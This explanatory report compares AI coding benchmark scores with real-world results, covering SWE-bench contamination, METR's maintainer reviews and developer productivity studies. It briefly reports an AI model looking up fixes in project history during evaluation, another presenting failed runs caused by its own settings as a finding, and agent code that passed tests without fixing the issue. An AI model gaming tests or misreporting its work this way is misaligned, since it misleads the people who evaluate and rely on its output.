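Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, and more than 80% come from five projects, according to Brand and Denain. A model's training data probably includes Django's code, its documentation and years of discussion about its bugs. When an issue mentions a display method, the model may be able to use that training to choose which folder to search.

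In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed a Django bug in 37 actions because the terms in the issue led it to the right file. In the disguised repository, it had to explore the folders, tests and configuration first, and it took 217 actions to reach the same fix. Both attempts would count the same in the pass rate, even though an engineer would wait noticeably longer for the second.

A company's own code is similarly unfamiliar to the model, though it usually has better names than a disguised repository. If the company uses Django, what the model has learned about the framework still helps. But the model has not memorised the company's files, conventions and past bugs, so it has to search for them.

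SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between public and private code. Besides its 731 public tasks, it has 276 private tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that early models did worse on the private tasks, with GPT-5 falling from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Morph lists newer results, including four models that were run with the same harness on both sets.

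| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |

All four scored 5 to 16 points lower on private code, though the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error. One likely reason is that they had memorised some of the public code. Another is copying, since Morph describes a report that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the fix in the project's history on 21 of 100 tasks in this harness. The startups' code may also be harder to work with, because the two sets contain different tasks from different projects.

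The private scores are probably the better guide for an engineer at a startup. But Scale AI made the private tasks much like the public ones, so a similar share may have faulty tests. If so, Muse Spark 1.1's private score of 51.5% could be well below what the model can do in those codebases, even if it has an unfair advantage on public code. Checking this would require auditing the private tasks, and outsiders don't have access to the code.

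## Would maintainers accept the code that passes?

Sound tests can show that a change works, but maintainers may still reject it. They also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other features. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted far fewer changes than had passed the hidden tests. The agents couldn't respond to the reviews, so the result applies to agents working alone, not to an engineer working with one.

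### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Epoch AI had already collected these changes by running GPT-5 and four Claude models on the benchmark. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

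The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before the original fixes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. METR asked them to judge each patch as they would at work, and either accept it or request changes.

The maintainers reviewed the changes without continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request) because METR couldn't keep it running on old versions of the projects. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to changes that came without new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This request favours the agents, because maintainers of a real project would often object.

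Maintainers saw several models' answers to the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR looked for this effect and found no sign of it.

### The human baseline

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average change about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

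METR scored the agents relative to this 68% baseline. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR divides 34 by 68 and reports 50%. METR reasons that even a good change has only a 68% chance of acceptance, so a model with a raw score of 34% must have written good changes about half the time. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

The division assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, so the adjustment may overstate the agents' performance. But the baseline also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human changes were finished versions that the projects had already approved, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them. With a sample of only 47, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to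 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### A gap of 24 points

Roughly 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and about 32% were acceptable to the maintainers after the adjustment, a gap of about 24 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers accepted just under 40% of the agents' test-passing changes, compared with 68% of the human ones.

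The small baseline sample can't explain a gap this large. Even if the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be between 15 and 20 points.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check, it had the maintainers read 31 failed changes for 27 issues, and found only one issue where a good change had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more unfair tests, at least among the hardest tasks. But even if a fifth of all the failed changes had been good, the gap would have shrunk by only about 9 points.

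Fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap either. METR tried a lower standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may be due to higher project standards or to a stricter reviewer.

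METR also used the results to estimate the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
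| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The maintainers' column is very rough. SWE-bench Verified gives only broad time ranges for its tasks, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so METR had to extrapolate to get figures as short as two minutes. METR also probably used the raw verdicts here, which would make the figures too low, since maintainers didn't accept all the human changes either. Still, 50 minutes is so much longer than 8 that someone who planned work around the test results would probably give the agent tasks that were much too long.

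### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, which covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards. Changes that broke something else in the project were more serious, and changes that didn't properly fix the issue were the worst. All of these changes had passed the hidden tests, so the tests overstated how often the agents' code worked, as well as how often a project would want it.

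The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers judged its code to be substantially worse.

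METR estimates that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which could mean that benchmark scores improve faster than the code does. But the evidence is weak. The difference isn't significant at the 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed.

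### What feedback would have to achieve

METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what agents can do, since the agents never got to revise their work. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

There is good reason to expect that one comment from a maintainer would be enough to fix a style problem. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents almost always followed a written rule about which of two conventions to use. A maintainer's comment is also a written rule, with the advantage that it addresses a mistake the agent has actually made. A change that breaks another feature or is based on a misunderstanding of the issue may take more than one comment to fix.

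By METR's averages, agents pass the tests on about 56 out of 100 tasks and produce an acceptable change on about 32. If usefulness means accepted code, the benchmark understates it only if feedback makes more than 24 of the other 68 changes acceptable, or about a third. About 24 of those 68 already pass the tests, so an engineer who made all of them acceptable through feedback would only match the benchmark score, and would have to fix some of the roughly 44 failing changes as well to beat it.

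That seems achievable, but we can't tell from METR's data whether it happens or how much of the engineer's time it would take. METR suggests a study that would help by comparing how long agents and humans take to reach a finished change, including rounds of review.

METR's result is strong evidence that one-shot scores overstate what these agents produce without help. It doesn't contradict Hobofan's comment about OTelBench, which described an assistant that a person sets up and directs. But it makes it harder to argue that the score is too low simply because the model got one attempt, since that attempt also wasn't reviewed by maintainers, who would often have rejected it.

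The study has little bearing on the context claim, because all its tasks were inside existing projects. But it adds to He and colleagues' evidence that an ordinary pass rate can leave out some of the extra demands of an existing project.

The changes METR studied were also small, with the human versions altering about 17 lines on average. A similar METR comparison in August 2025 used changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. METR warns against comparing the two results directly. Agents might do worse on larger changes, which give them more chances to make a mistake a reviewer would notice, but the March study can't show this.

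### Newer models and broader work

None of METR's five models is current. Epoch AI has tested much newer ones against the standards it sets for its own employees, though only part of the work was programming. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help.

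Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work against a rubric listing what an employee's version would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They consider this a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

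Work can run properly and still be wrong. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token budgets too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report would probably have passed this work, but a colleague who read the report carefully would have sent it back.

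Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so an engineer shouldn't rely on a model to judge whether its own change is ready.

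The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark results is evidence that benchmarks can miss something that matters at work. But it comes from a small number of tasks at one research group, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the gap in a software project. In the October round, the models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgement. The averages across all tasks may therefore understate how well the models program.

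Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes the models look worse, because dropping tasks once models can do them tends to leave the ones they can't do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job.

An 82% score is the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks passed, so a task with ten equally weighted requirements would typically need about two repairs. How much time the assistant saves depends on how hard the mistakes are to find.

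### When reviewers point to existing code

Reviewers sometimes point contributors to code that their pull request didn't touch. In Phoenix, an open-source project, an agent changed the documentation to explain how to evaluate a table of data. A reviewer suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, an existing function they considered the more common choice for large batches. Ordinary hidden tests wouldn't fail documentation that recommended the less common function.

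*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often comments on agents' pull requests refer to existing code, or another existing part of the repository, outside the proposed change, and whether this happens more in large repositories. A program looked up the names used in 92,042 comments from 2,034 GitHub repositories and found such a reference in 6.5% of the comments. The true share is probably higher, since the program misses many references, such as when a comment describes a function without naming it.

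The references were more common in larger repositories. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment contained one were 1.35 times as high, which would raise a 6.5% chance to about 8.6%. A large repository contains more names, so a word in a comment is more likely to match one by accident, but Farrag estimated the number of accidental matches at each size and found that they didn't account for the increase.

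Most of the increase seems to occur between small repositories and those with a few thousand code files. The data are too imprecise to show whether it continues in larger repositories.

This modestly supports jakozaur's side of the Hacker News argument, because a contributor to a large project seems to have more existing code to overlook. But human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and the slight difference Farrag found between agents and humans was too small to establish that agents have a special problem. The comparison is also imperfect because many of the agents' pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the project well and may have told the agent where to look.

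Reviewers in large projects may mention existing code more often simply because there is more of it, so a mention doesn't always mean that the contributor made a mistake.

These comments show how an engineer can point an assistant to a precedent it missed. The reviewer names the function, and the agent can open it and copy the pattern. One-shot benchmarks leave out this step, which supports hobofan's position better than the size of the codebase does. But if only 6.5% of comments, or even two or three times as many, point to existing code, most of the feedback an agent gets must be about something else.

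### Acceptance rates on GitHub

Maintainers on GitHub decide on many pull requests from agents, and they accept them less often than human ones in the same popular repositories, according to research that Farrag reviews. One of the studies found that pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than human ones by the same authors in the same projects.

The reasons are similar to those METR's maintainers gave. When Claude Code's pull requests needed revision, the main causes were bugs, documentation and the project's standards. When maintainers gave a reason for rejecting one, it usually concerned the project's particular circumstances.

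These acceptance rates can't be compared with METR's, because METR's maintainers judged every change that passed the tests, while maintainers on GitHub see only what someone decided to submit. Suppose a developer asks an agent for 100 changes, throws away 40, improves 25 and submits those along with the 35 left unedited. Maintainers merge 48 of the 60, including 28 of the unedited ones. The acceptance rate on GitHub is 80%, but only 28 of the agent's 100 changes were merged as the agent wrote them.

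Both percentages are correct, but the 28% is closer to what METR measured. The 48 merged changes are closer to what an engineer means by a useful assistant, but the 80% leaves out the work of discarding 40 changes and improving 25. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they keep the difficult ones, the agent's acceptance rate will be higher than it would be on a random selection of the project's work.

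Other kinds of selection lower the merge rate. Researchers sorted one set of rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. An abandoned or duplicate pull request may contain good code. Maintainers also merge agents' pull requests less often when the repository is more popular or the change is larger, so the average depends on which projects and tasks a study includes.

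Maintainers reject many pull requests without explaining why. In another study that Farrag cites, most of the rejected agent pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code. Farrag's data consist entirely of such comments, so they may reveal little about the pull requests that maintainers closed without comment.

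## What happens when developers use assistants in their own repositories?

A developer can get an AI-written change merged and still have spent longer on it than they would have without AI, so researchers have to compare similar work with and without an assistant to tell whether it saves time. METR did this in early 2025 and found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Its follow-up later that year suggested that AI saved time, but the size of the saving is uncertain because so many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Larger studies count what developers produce instead, and most find that AI greatly increases the amount of code but has a much smaller effect on finished software.

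### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. Sixteen open-source developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on in their own projects. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards.

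In a trial, developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. These developers misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a reason to be cautious about stories like hobofan's and derfurth's on Hacker News.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five:

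- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, with an average of five years and 1,500 saved changes in them. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The repositories were large and complex, averaging ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
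- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The trial was too small to test these explanations separately, and Becker and colleagues present them as suggestive.

### What the slowdown means for the context claim

These repositories had most of what hobofan and ndriscoll thought an assistant needs, including established frameworks and years of code to copy. The assistants still slowed these developers down, so those resources were not enough to make the tools of early 2025 useful to them.

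The trial doesn't test the context claim, though, because nobody did matching tasks in an empty folder. It also measured time, which depends on how fast the developer works alone as well as on how good the assistant is. Existing code can help both of them. In this invented example, the context claim is true and the assistant still wastes time in the mature repository:

| | Small new program | Mature repository |
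|---|---|---|
| Assistant's code works | 40% of attempts | 60% of attempts |
| Developer working alone | 90 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Developer with the assistant | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

The assistant does better in the mature repository, but the developer's unaided speed improves even more because they already know which file to change and which function to copy. Someone new to the same repository might need two hours alone and one hour with the assistant. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups in small new projects and in codebases the developer doesn't know.

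Knowing a particular repository is different from being an experienced programmer, and the evidence on how general experience affects the benefit from assistants is mixed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials at three companies of autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. Among the 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers on GitHub, found that the gains went to senior developers.

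The slowdown counts against the looser form of the transfer claim, at least for early 2025. Someone who knew that the best models could resolve about half the issues in SWE-bench Verified would probably have expected them to save these developers some time. Becker and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest.

They also had early results from agents working alone on tasks in several of the same repositories. The agents often got the core of the task right but left out documentation, tests or style fixes. Testing only the core behaviour would have missed these gaps.

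### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and the same method of randomly allowing or forbidding AI. It covers 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% (longer) | +2% to +39% |
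| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (shorter) | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (shorter) | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took returning developers about 82 minutes with it, and new developers about 96. The signs are easy to misread because METR calls the returning developers' result "a speedup of -18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% longer to 18% shorter.

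The margins of error for both later estimates include zero, so chance alone could explain either saving. METR is more concerned that the data leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

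Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on 60 of them and 50 minutes on the other 40. If the developer submits only the first 60 to the experiment, the measured saving is 5%, while the average across all 100 tasks is 23%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Its lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made developers less willing to take part. Some were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. For example, a developer who runs several agents at once may not know how many minutes to record for each task.

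An analyst who writes as TFD tried to estimate the size of the selection bias from METR's published data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a time saving of 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable observed cases. This raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose values that favour a high figure, so 20% is a saving that selection could plausibly have hidden, not a measured one.

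The follow-up gives no sign that assistants save more time in newer projects. METR recruited the 47 new developers from a wider range of repositories, including smaller and less mature ones, and the estimated time saving for these developers was smaller than for the returning ones. But the two margins of error overlap almost completely, and the groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

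METR has considered other designs, including fixed tasks like the one in its November pilot. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the work AI does best, but developers would no longer be doing work they had chosen in their own repositories.

### New projects and old ones

Experiments on small, self-contained tasks produced very different results from METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues describe one in which developers wrote a basic web server that had to pass a few visible tests. Those with AI finished 56% faster. This setup is close to a bare task with a human in the loop, and its result would have been a very poor predictor of what happened in METR's mature repositories. But the tools and developers also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much the surrounding code mattered.

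Research at Stanford University compares new and existing projects more directly. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, presents estimates from a project that covers more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. Developers call a new project greenfield and an existing one brownfield. These are the estimated productivity gains from AI, based on data up to early 2025:

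| | Greenfield | Brownfield |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 0–10% |

(The slides give slightly different ranges in two places, and this table covers both.)

Denisov-Blanch measured productivity with a model that estimates how a panel of 10 to 15 experts would rate each code change, based on its quality, its complexity and how long it would take to write, instead of counting lines or pull requests. The model's ratings correlate with those of real experts at above 0.85. At one company, pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI, but rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level and useful output rose by only 1%. Counting pull requests would have greatly overstated how much AI helped there.

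The comparison favours jakozaur's side of the Hacker News argument, and it separates simple from complex tasks, which removes one obvious explanation for the gap. But it measures the gain against what developers produce without AI, so the gain could be lower in existing projects either because the assistant does worse there or because developers who know the code do better without it. Denisov-Blanch also calls the figures "orientative guidelines". Companies volunteer for the research by connecting their own repositories, according to Stanford's project page. Another slide shows the gain shrinking steadily as a codebase grows, but Denisov-Blanch labels it illustrative, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement.

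*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a newer study that Denisov-Blanch co-wrote, reaches a similar result with a different measure. It followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who studied repository rules.) In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

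Developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already much more productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He et al. instead compared each developer before and after adoption, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's pull requests rise by 40% after adoption while those colleagues' rise by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 27% (1.4 divided by 1.1).

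In repositories created since 2022, developers opened 44% more pull requests after they adopted AI. In older repositories, the increase was 12%, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

The age of the code may not be the cause. The company's oldest code dates from 2012 and is written in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. Developers may also have moved some of their work to the newer repositories as they adopted AI. That would raise the count in the newer repositories and lower it in the older ones, even if the assistant were equally good in both.

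By 2026, a repository from 2022 could have four years of code, with tests and a consistent modern framework. The result is therefore evidence that assistants help more in younger codebases, not that they help more without a codebase. It also fits hobofan's experience of repositories with the setup done and good examples in place, since those conditions are probably more common in recent code than in a core from 2012.

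### A doubling of pull requests

The company in this study met its target. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that a developer with typical AI usage in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. Their estimates of a single average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

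The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Extra working days account for no more than a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues still can't say how valuable the added code was, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired mistakes in new AI-written code.

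Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. A merged pull request in April 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that a person had approved of the code than one from a year earlier. METR's maintainers, by contrast, read every change they judged.

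The company did not start reverting more of its changes, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But many problems don't lead to a revert, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* cites less encouraging figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, where bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than productivity.

This company also offered unusually favourable conditions for AI. It did not limit tool spending, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He et al. regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

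### From pull requests to finished features

A developer can open twice as many pull requests without the company finishing twice as many features. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for increases in both at 718 companies, using records from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics platform. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover code, calendars and Jira, a tool where teams list planned work and mark it as done.

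Companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences to compare early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. The comparison works if the companies would have followed similar trends without AI, which seems reasonable but is hard to prove.

After a company adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. They did not finish significantly more Jira issues or epics (Jira's term for whole features or projects). The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a smaller gain remains possible.

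Chen and Stratton tested whether teams were finishing the same number of jobs but taking on bigger ones. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. They did find a bottleneck in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

This looks different from the company that He and colleagues studied, where human review became less frequent and less thorough. Both patterns could be responses to the same shortage of reviewers. A company can keep its standards and let changes queue, which limits how much work gets finished, or it can accept changes with less scrutiny, which shifts the risk to whoever uses or maintains the software.

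### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured the gains at more stages of development, using the public activity of over 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A developer matched from the same week might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of the effect.

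The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of edits, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users. Interactive agents here are those that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
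| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues added together the effects of successive tools, including agents that work without supervision, and found a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases.

People often try a new tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool seem to increase output. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. With Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, commits rose by 23%. That increase may partly be a real benefit of Docker, but even if all of it came from busy periods, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

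Their explanation is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. They fitted a simple model to the autocomplete figures. If one stage's output is multiplied by A and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

`(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)`

The 0.75 reflects how strongly each stage depends on the one before it. The exponents come from an estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If the amount of code doubles, the next three stages grow by about 43%, 25% and 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code could raise the next stage by at most 59%.

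Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. Interactive agents produced more files, commits and pull requests than it predicts, probably because they help directly with the later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. Better tools could therefore relax the limits that the model treats as fixed.

The percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The 62% figure is the better guide for a full-time engineer.

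Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. A project that releases monthly will still have 12 releases a year if each contains twice as many features. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not be finding the good ones among so many.

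The effect on total output can look even smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Much AI-written code presumably replaces code that people would have written anyway.

### Why a correct score can still mislead

A benchmark could measure a model's coding ability perfectly and still fail to predict any of these results. In another invented case, a feature takes ten working days, with three spent writing the code, two on review, and five on deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it. An assistant that performs exactly as its benchmark score suggests cuts the coding to one day, so the feature takes eight days and a team that builds one feature at a time finishes 25% more of them. If reviews then become harder and take three days, the gain falls to 11%. If the team builds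 many features in parallel and its reviewers were already fully booked, it may finish no more than before.

None of this makes the score wrong, but a higher score wouldn't necessarily help much. Eliminating the feature's one day of coding would save less time than halving the five days around it. Surrounding code has the same limitation. A good example of tracing in a neighboring service might raise the assistant's chance of success from 60% to 80%, but it won't give a busy reviewer more time. It might make the change easier to review if the new code resembles code the reviewer has seen, but none of these studies measured that.

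A benchmark score also can't reflect how well people choose which tasks to give an assistant. The developers who withheld tasks from METR's experiment seemed to know which ones suited AI, but METR's first trial shows that such judgements can be badly wrong.

Measures of time saved and extra releases also miss some benefits. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest gain, with about 86% more pull requests. Many had written little code before, so even an assistant that fails fairly often could let them fix a small bug they would otherwise have passed to someone else. Some developers in METR's first trial said working with AI took less effort, which might be worthwhile even if the task takes a little longer.
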